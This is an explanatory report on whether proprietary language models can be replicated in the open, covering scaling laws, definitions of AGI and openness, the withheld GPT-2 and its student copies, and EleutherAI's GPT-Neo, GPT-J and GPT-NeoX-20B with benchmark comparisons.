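# Open large language models and artificial general intelligence: can proprietary systems be replicated in the open?

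## What is meant by AGI, by an open model and by replication

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the program again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the assistants of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use such models. Each company sells access to its strongest models but does not release them. Since 2019 researchers, volunteers and rival companies have tried to build equivalents that anyone can download. Many of them regarded language models as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, and did not want a few firms to own it.

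### How developers make a language model, and why it costs so much

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The model is a long sequence of multiplications and additions involving a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the developer adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting values are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights file can run and alter the model.

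OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard example. About 60% of its training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from a collection of linked web pages, two sets of books and English Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). After pretraining, a model only continues text. Post-training, a further round of training on other material, makes it follow instructions, reason at length or operate other software. The product a customer uses usually has further layers, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search, and an outsider cannot tell which part of the product produced a given answer (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*).

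Most of the expense lies in the arithmetic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for it that the whole field now uses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes about as follows. To process one token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives

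6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they use the exact parameter count, which is slightly smaller. A machine performing a quadrillion operations per second would need ten years to complete them. The rule leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which made up less than 10% of the total in models of that period. Some later models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

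In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million. Including trial runs and failures, his estimate was $49 million. These are outside estimates with wide margins, but the ratios between costs are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. Cottier estimated that, across projects of this type, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. A bug in OpenAI's filtering software left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and Brown and colleagues did not correct this because they could not afford to train the model again.

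### Scaling laws, and why some people saw a road to AGI

OpenAI's readiness to spend on this scale rested on a regularity. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each: the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. When the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss follows

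L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent is small, so progress is dear. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take roughly a million times the compute. But the curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude, and a developer could therefore estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. GPT-3 extended the trend by a further factor of a hundred with only slight departures.

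The formula is only a fit to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that different experimental conditions give different slopes, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

They had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and little into more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, based on a much larger experiment that involved more than 400 models, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). To test this, its researchers spent the compute budget of an existing model, Gopher, on a model a quarter of the size with about four times the text. The new model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than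 two. Rethink Priorities estimates that this approach reached GPT-3's level with about a third of the compute, so copying GPT-3 was no longer the most efficient way to equal it.

The falling loss excited people because a range of abilities came with it. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and tested them on dozens of tasks, such as translation, trivia and three-digit arithmetic, without training them specially for any of these. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Averaged over 42 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), accuracy rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. On one trivia test, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, higher than models that other researchers had specially trained to answer such questions from memory.

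Training models only to predict text seemed to produce general competence as a by-product, and the results improved at a known rate as spending increased. The scaling hypothesis is that essentially the same methods, applied on a larger scale, could lead to AI that transforms society. These results don't establish the hypothesis, because the formula predicts the loss but not which abilities appear at which loss. Critics quoted by Brown and colleagues denied that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "the path forward". Brown and colleagues still thought scaling was promising, but they also expected pure text prediction to run into limits and proposed supplementing it with human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images.

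How close a model is to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's Charter, which measures AGI by "economically valuable work", with Google DeepMind's preference for "most cognitive tasks", and regards both definitions as political instruments. Forecasters often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed grading systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and replaced the two categories with five levels.

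*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten abilities taken from psychometrics, each worth 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models, since superseded, scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth, and the scale deliberately excludes economic usefulness. A system could therefore do a great deal of paid work, and count as AGI or nearly so by a commercial definition, while scoring zero on one of the ten abilities.

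More evidence of what models can do has not settled the matter. After a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about what to call it, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The same thing happened in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the new GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. A few weeks later, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could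 arrive by 2028*.

### Degrees of openness

The word "open" is used almost as loosely. The least open models are proprietary ones, which the developer runs on its own computers and offers through an app or a paid interface. Customers can send and receive text, but they cannot inspect the weights or be sure that they will be using the same model next month. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT differed by up to 60%. Neither version of GPT-3.5, one of those models, is still available, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

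An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, along with enough code to run it. The developer cannot withdraw or silently change copies that others have stored. Users can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples, for purposes the developer never intended, but they do not learn how the developer made it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and enough documentation for others to train it again.

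The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under version 1.0, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get any parts that are public or for sale.

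The definition does not require developers to release all their training data, and this was its most disputed point. Some critics argue that nobody can reproduce or properly audit a model without the full data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, replies that the law often permits training on data that cannot legally be shared, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes the critics' point about reproduction, since a model can meet the definition even when outsiders lack some of its training data. The label "fully open", as defined above, is stricter on this point.

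Even the milder requirement excludes most of what people call open. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and three other models met it, but that Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, both available for download, did not, because components were missing or the legal terms were too restrictive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the definition calls for. Mozilla chose the 16 itself, and the report's introduction praises a Swiss public model released with data and code, so the finding concerns prominent models and does not show that complete releases no longer exist. Half of the ten most used models in an earlier Mozilla report carried an approved open-source licence, but according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the licence alone does not make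 them open-source AI.

### Three meanings of replication

Replicating a model can mean matching its performance, rebuilding its method, or repeating its training run.

Equal performance is the loosest of these claims. The builder may use another design, other data and a different amount of compute, or may train the new model on the outputs of the old one, which is called distillation. Equal performance is enough for a user who wants a free substitute, and for anyone worried about who can obtain a dangerous ability. The claim is hard to check because a model's score depends on the test conditions. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues measured 76.2% for GPT-3 when the prompt contained no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, all from the same weights. Software around the model can change the score even more. AGI Society cites two results for GPT-6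 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a system in unfamiliar environments whose goals it has to infer. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A rival that scored 62.7% would match Astra running on the standard software, but hardly the product that OpenAI sells.

Rebuilding the method means using the same architecture (the arrangement of the model's computations), size, kind and quantity of text, and stages of training as the original, as far as outsiders know them. If this works, it is evidence that the published account is correct and that nothing undisclosed was necessary. A failure is harder to interpret, because the account may be incomplete or the team inexperienced.

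Reproducing a model, in the sense used elsewhere in science, means repeating its training run. *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility this way, as independent researchers obtaining the same results from the same data, code and training conditions. Outsiders can attempt this only with a fully open model. Even then they may not get an exact copy, because, according to the Open Source Initiative, the creators of a large model have trouble repeating their own training reliably.

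Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities strictly defines a replication as a model trained from random starting values, with an architecture identical to the original's, whose performance differs by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. Random starting values rule out adapting someone else's weights. The definition does not require the same training data, which for GPT-3 nobody outside OpenAI had. It also excludes a model that reaches GPT-3's scores with a better design, and Cottier classifies such work as "incremental research". The definition suits a historian who wants to know whether a deliberate copy succeeded, but it suits the question of access less well, because a better model with a different architecture gives other people the same abilities and more.

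This report uses nine cases, from the copies of GPT-2 that students made in 2019 to the open-weight models of late 2026, to address three questions. The first is whether outsiders can replicate a proprietary model, in which of these senses, and how long after the original. In 2026 Mozilla estimated the lag in performance at about four months. The second is whether replication matters for AGI, as companies arguing both for and against open release say it does. The third is how openness helps research and how it makes AI less safe.

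## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model and two student copies

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and declined to release its largest version. It released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and some of the code. Within four months an undergraduate in Munich had trained a model of the same size, but it was poor. Two master's students at Brown University then trained a copy that came close to the original.

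### The staged release

The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. To find pages of reasonable quality, its researchers followed links on the forum Reddit that had received at least three points from other users. The model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, but not reliably. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

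OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters (a count it later corrected to 124 million), but withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would at first limit how many could and leave time for discussion.

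Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Jack Clark, who then headed OpenAI's policy team, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that they accused the company of marketing a trinket, betraying academic norms and the openness in its own name, or making claims about a world it did not understand.

OpenAI released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Larger models wrote more coherent text, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that staged release let OpenAI watch what people did with a weaker model before deciding about a stronger one. OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to study the risks. At Cornell, people rated the credibility of the models' text at 6.07 out of 10 for the May version,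 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the largest. The small gain from the August version to the largest made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but when OpenAI monitored public forums, it found only talk of misuse and nobody building anything. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not observe states or skilled criminal groups by monitoring forums.

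### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, a computer science student at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros on preparing data and testing code. The training run, the expensive part, cost him nothing because Google lent him the hardware.

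*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, draws on interviews with the people involved to describe how this happened. A Google programme gave researchers free use of its TPUs, chips designed for training neural networks. Leahy's first allocation had too little memory for a model of this size, and he had more or less given up when Google's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He mentioned what he had been trying to build, and they offered him a whole cluster, which he used for about a week of training. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000 and believed his machine was more powerful than OpenAI's.

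OpenAI had published code for the model's structure, which Leahy estimated was about 80% of what he needed. He had to guess at much of the rest, including the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. He assumed that OpenAI had used Adam, which stores two running averages for every parameter. Adam did not fit in his chips' memory, so he used Adafactor, which needs less. He was also unsure how OpenAI had used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. He did not know the learning-rate schedule either, which sets how large the adjustments are as training goes on.

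The data posed a similar problem. Leahy collected his own pages from newer Reddit links, and he probably extracted and cleaned the text differently from OpenAI. He guessed that OpenAI had joined its documents with a marker between them. He also made a change of his own, drawing only on longer texts 70% of the time, and forgot to include some of the shorter ones.

In June he announced that he had replicated GPT-2, before he had properly measured his model's performance. He had let training text leak into his test text, used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand, and taken his sample passages from a half-trained version. OpenAI helped him measure it again, and he published the results in *Addendum* (2019).

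They are perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss L, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token:

perplexity = e^L

A model that always divided its probability equally among 20 candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Test text | Best model before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Copy's extra loss |
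|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 39.14 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 0.85 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages from novels) | 99 | 8.63 | 109.47 | 2.54 |
| PTB (mostly newspaper text) | 46.54 | 36.51 | 202.29 | 1.71 |

The last column comes from taking logarithms. For WikiText2, ln 43.79 − ln 18.67 = 3.78 − 2.93 = 0.85. Since e^−0.85 is about 0.43, the copy gave the correct word, on (geometric) average, only 43% of the probability that GPT-2 gave it. On LAMBADA it gave less than a tenth. By the scaling formula of Kaplan and colleagues, cutting a loss from 3.78 to 2.93 through extra compute alone would take more than a hundred times as much compute, though this is only a rough guide because they fitted the formula to other text. But Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and his model scored worse than even the records that GPT-2 had broken. He judged its writing worse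 than that of the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

Nobody established the cause. Leahy blamed his training setup and thought he had found its faults, which he said were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably the wrong optimizer settings. Leahy did not train the model again, so neither explanation was tested.

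### Why he planned to release it, and why he did not

Leahy had promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding knowledge out of greed. Wen Geng quotes him in *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own* as saying, "Information should be free." He also argued that society would cope better with machine-written falsehoods if people knew about them and confronted the problem early. The secrecy also attracted him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that copying something scary was cooler than copying something ordinary.

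Leahy wrote to OpenAI when he published his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. They described in more detail how propagandists might use such a model, citing Russia's social media campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish his model.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, then changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. The researcher granted that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that if other researchers mocked and undercut every developer who paused to examine a model, the developers of far more dangerous systems would learn to hurry. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become the first well-known example of someone breaking a norm of caution. His addendum also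 gave a technical reason against release, which was that someone might save compute by continuing the training from his weights.

Some readers replied that withholding a model weaker than one already freely available was purely symbolic, and that the gesture let Leahy turn an embarrassing failure into a contribution to history. He accepted the first point. He wrote that the poor result had at first inclined him to release the weights after all, but that he withheld them as a sign of good faith because someone's copy would eventually work. The suspicion about his motives is harder to settle, but flattery is a weak explanation for his change of mind, because an hour of attention from OpenAI had not changed his decision. His argument was about norms, so the weakness of his model does not refute it. However, a norm needs other people to follow it, and the next students who tried to copy GPT-2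 did not follow this one.

### OpenGPT-2

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced a second copy in *OpenGPT-2*. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and they put its weights online. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown with no previous experience of language modelling. Their one great advantage over Leahy was Grover's code.

Zellers and his team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover to write and detect fake news. He thought the greater danger was denying such models to researchers who could work on defences. In May his team held back its largest text generator, as OpenAI had, but published the full training code. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted this code to GPT-2's task and left its settings almost unchanged. Leahy had to guess, but they could use choices that another team had already tried on a large model and a similarly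 large amount of text.

The students still had to rebuild the data. They gathered Reddit links with more than three votes, extracted the text, and kept only the English pages. They removed near-duplicates by comparing overlapping runs of five words, and discarded documents of fewer than 128 tokens. They also left out Wikipedia, because several test sets draw on it. OpenAI's published samples showed that its documents ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens, so the two collections differed. The students wrote to GPT-2's creators for details and got no answer.

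The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again supplied the computing for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted more published work that showed off its TPUs. Gokaslan also said that Google staff asked the pair to release the model quietly because Leahy's project had drawn too much attention. Google also gained because engineers write training code for a particular type of chip, so people who build on a model trained with TPUs find it easier to keep using them.

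OpenGPT-2 followed GPT-2's method as far as OpenAI had published it. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane describes them as generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest.

The students also published their dataset, OpenWebText, which has outlasted their model. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in November but never its dataset or training code, so researchers who wanted comparable text used the students' version. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, OpenWebText was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February.

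### Secrecy as a safeguard

The public could download a model nearly equal to GPT-2 a little over six months after GPT-2 was announced, and about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full version. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, including the style of a conspiracy forum. Neither team consulted OpenAI's policy staff first. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. An employee later told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the last version.

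Leahy's failure is some evidence that secrecy can work. He had the right number of parameters and enough hardware, but lost most of the performance because of details that OpenAI had not published. This protection lasts only until somebody else publishes settings that work, as Grover's team did for its own reasons. The cost of training was a stronger obstacle, but in both cases a company that wanted to promote its chips removed it. OpenGPT-2 is stronger evidence than Leahy's failure, because one successful team can make the weights available to everyone, even if other teams fail. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since they had already described the model and released a smaller one. Leahy later took a similar view of GPT-3. After co-founding EleutherAI, a group that rebuilt such models, he told the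 Open Source Initiative that publishing the paper had done 99% of the damage. He still wanted laboratories to be free to withhold a truly dangerous system.

It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse at any stage. Clark concluded in 2024 that the abuses OpenAI had predicted happened, but mostly with much better models that came out much later. He also suspected that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies, because people would have been less eager to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account of his motives fits this, though it is only one case.

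In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described the episode as excessive caution. It said it had been preparing for AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated the systems of the day as more dangerous than they looked. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called this a rewriting of history. He said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had assumed a sudden leap, and that releasing a model in steps and learning from each one was the same policy OpenAI was now recommending. The 2019 announcement supports his account, since the dangers it lists are fake news, impersonation and spam, though OpenAI added that it expected such concerns to grow over time.

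### Rebuilding GPT-2 today

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become an exercise for hobbyists. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated that the original training cost about $43,000, based on 32 TPU chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. It took just over three hours on eight NVIDIA processors and cost about $73, roughly 600 times less. His program includes many later improvements, so it reproduces only GPT-2's performance. Training a model of GPT-2's full size costs more. Gwern, in *'GPT-2' directory*, lists a guide to training one with 1.6 billion parameters in 24 hours for $672. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how to rebuild the smallest GPT-2 at that price.

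In 2024 Clark put the cost of retraining GPT-2 at $250 to $500 and argued that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. This is a good argument against withholding a model forever, but a weaker one against delaying its release by several months, which was all OpenAI had attempted.

Even so, cheap copies of the smallest GPT-2 can differ from the original in ways that don't show up in their loss. For *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) trained several copies, fine-tuned them and OpenAI's model on the same instructions and answers, and had another language model grade their replies to new instructions. OpenAI's model consistently scored higher, even though some of the copies had a lower loss on test text. In July Thomas fixed a bug in the grading. The fix changed the order of his own models, but OpenAI's still ranked first.

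His first hypothesis was that a good score needed knowledge, which depended on the content of the training text, as well as skill at prediction. In the results he published in April in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, two copies trained on web pages selected for educational value scored about 16, while three with clearly lower losses scored about 11. The hypothesis could explain the differences among his copies but not OpenAI's lead, because he believed OpenAI's training text was as loosely selected as most of his own.

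By July, Thomas thought the amount of training text was a more likely cause. He had trained his models on the amount recommended in theory for their size. (At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, the smallest GPT-2 would need about 2.5 billion tokens.) As far as he could find out, OpenAI had used much more, and he set out to test the idea by overtraining a copy.

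## EleutherAI's attempt to rebuild GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in 2020 but did not release the weights. It sold access through an interface and licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Connor Leahy, whose copy of GPT-2 had failed a year earlier, soon joined other volunteers to build an equivalent model and give it away. Their group, EleutherAI, released three generations of models, each the largest working English model of its kind that the public could download. It never trained a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters; its largest had 20 billion.

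### Volunteers and borrowed processors

The project began on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, when Leahy joked that someone should replicate GPT-3 and a friend took him seriously. In July 2020 Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black opened a Discord server to try it. EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a retrospective on its first year that they had little else to do at the height of the pandemic and did not expect to get far.

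Most of the early members came from outside academic machine learning. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe them as software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid, and anyone could join the server, read nearly all the discussions and start helping. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, Leahy said his own reasons were that he thought models like GPT-3 were the future and carried severe risks. He said he could not study those risks in small models because the behaviour that interested him did not show up clearly in them.

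Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from his work on GPT-2, but the group calculated that training a full-size model on them would take more than two years. In December 2020 CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing, offered its GPUs, the graphics processors on which most developers train models. No money changed hands, but EleutherAI promised in return to thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights, and make a smaller version that would be cheaper to run. CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could use, and liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly. As with the copies of GPT-2, the volunteers could train large models only because companies that wanted to promote their hardware lent it to them.

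### The Pile

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text, and Leahy complained that nobody outside the company knew what one of the model's two book collections contained. The volunteers therefore assembled their own corpus. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as 825 GiB (about 886 billion bytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources.

Most developers at the time relied on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Gao and colleagues wanted more variety, because earlier research suggested that varied text helps a model handle unfamiliar material and that a model can learn a specialised field from fairly little text. They chose many of the smaller collections to teach particular skills. Code from the website GitHub would help with programming, a set of mathematical problems would address a known weakness of language models, and whole books would help a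 model keep track of long passages.

They also repeated the collections they rated most highly, so one pass through the Pile included Wikipedia three times and most of the web pages once. With this weighting, the sources included Common Crawl (18% of the text), biomedical papers (14%), a book collection called Books3 (12%), an enlarged version of the students' OpenWebText (10%), scientific preprints (9%) and program code (just under 8%).

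To test the mix, Gao and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 gigabytes of text. One used the Pile, one used a filtered version of Common Crawl called CC-100, and one used raw Common Crawl. They measured the results in bits per byte, which makes models comparable even if they cut text into tokens differently:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

On held-out text from the Pile, the Pile model scored 0.94, the raw Common Crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33 (lower is better). This comparison favours the Pile, since the test text came from the same 22 sources as that model's training text. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the Pile and CC-100 models were practically tied, with accuracies of 50.1% and 49.7%. The mix clearly helped with science, law and code, and did not harm the prediction of ordinary prose.

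CC-100's poor result on the Pile surprised Gao and colleagues. Its makers had discarded pages that were too different from Wikipedia or too similar to it, and Gao and colleagues suspected that this had removed the variety a general model needs.

Books3 came from a private file-sharing site that, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, had no permission from the copyright owners to distribute the books. They published a table showing, for each source, whether the data was public, whether its use complied with the host's terms and whether its authors had consented. They argued that American law allowed their use of the data because it was non-commercial and served a different purpose from the original works. Few developers were as candid about their data, but the writers still had no choice about whether their books were used.

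### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI regarded its first models, GPT-Neo, as practice. It trained versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on TPUs, left them in storage for several months and released them in March 2021, expecting little interest. The larger one processed 420 billion tokens during training, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B*.

GPT-J-6B followed in June. Ben Wang wrote new, simpler training code for it, and training took about five weeks on a cluster of Google's TPUs, according to InfoQ (2021). EleutherAI's model card compares it with a smaller, 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, using scores OpenAI had reported. GPT-J scored 69.7% on LAMBADA, against 70.3% for OpenAI's model, and 76.5% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, against 78.0%. It scored slightly higher on a test of pronouns and slightly lower on a test of choosing plausible continuations.

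At this size, the volunteers nearly matched OpenAI's performance, using different data and about a quarter more compute. Unlike Leahy's copy of GPT-2, GPT-J is good evidence that outsiders by then knew enough to build a model of its size.

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 NVIDIA A100 GPUs from CoreWeave (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). Searching for good settings at full size would have taken too much computing power, so the team chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had reported for its models with 13 and 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI (2022) released the model for download on 9 February 2022 under a licence that permits commercial use.

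The team also departed from GPT-3's design in several places. The most important change was rotary embeddings, a technique that members who read Chinese had found on a Chinese blog. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, and rotary embeddings rotate part of that list by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are. A coding error also gave two parts of every layer separate normalisation steps (which keep the numbers in a workable range) instead of the shared one the team had intended. The team noticed too late to restart training, though small experiments suggested the error did no harm.

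Each of the 150,000 training steps used about 3.15 million tokens, or 472 billion in all. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, the training compute was

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP,

which is about 18% of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. A later retrospective by EleutherAI gives 400 billion tokens, which would make the share 15%. The running time favours the larger figure. At the reported speed of 117 trillion operations per second, 96 processors perform 7.4 × 10²² operations in the reported 1,830 hours. To save memory, the software did part of each calculation twice, which raises the six in the formula to about eight, and 8 × 20 billion × 472 billion comes to 7.6 × 10²².

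| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 18% |

The team had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, at about 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3. The loss was still falling, so they kept training. They ended up with about 24 tokens per parameter, which happened to be close to the ratio of 20 that the Chinchilla researchers recommended a few months later.

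Black and colleagues then tested their models and OpenAI's with the same software, giving no examples in the prompt. They estimated that Curie, one of the models OpenAI sold, had 6.7 billion parameters, though OpenAI had not confirmed its size.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
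| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 34.2 |

GPT-NeoX-20B beat Curie on all six tests and lost to the full GPT-3 on every one except subtraction. It came within a few points of GPT-3 on LAMBADA but was far behind on factual questions. Its strength in arithmetic probably came from the mathematics in the Pile. Black and colleagues warned against treating that strength as evidence of better reasoning, because other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in its training text.

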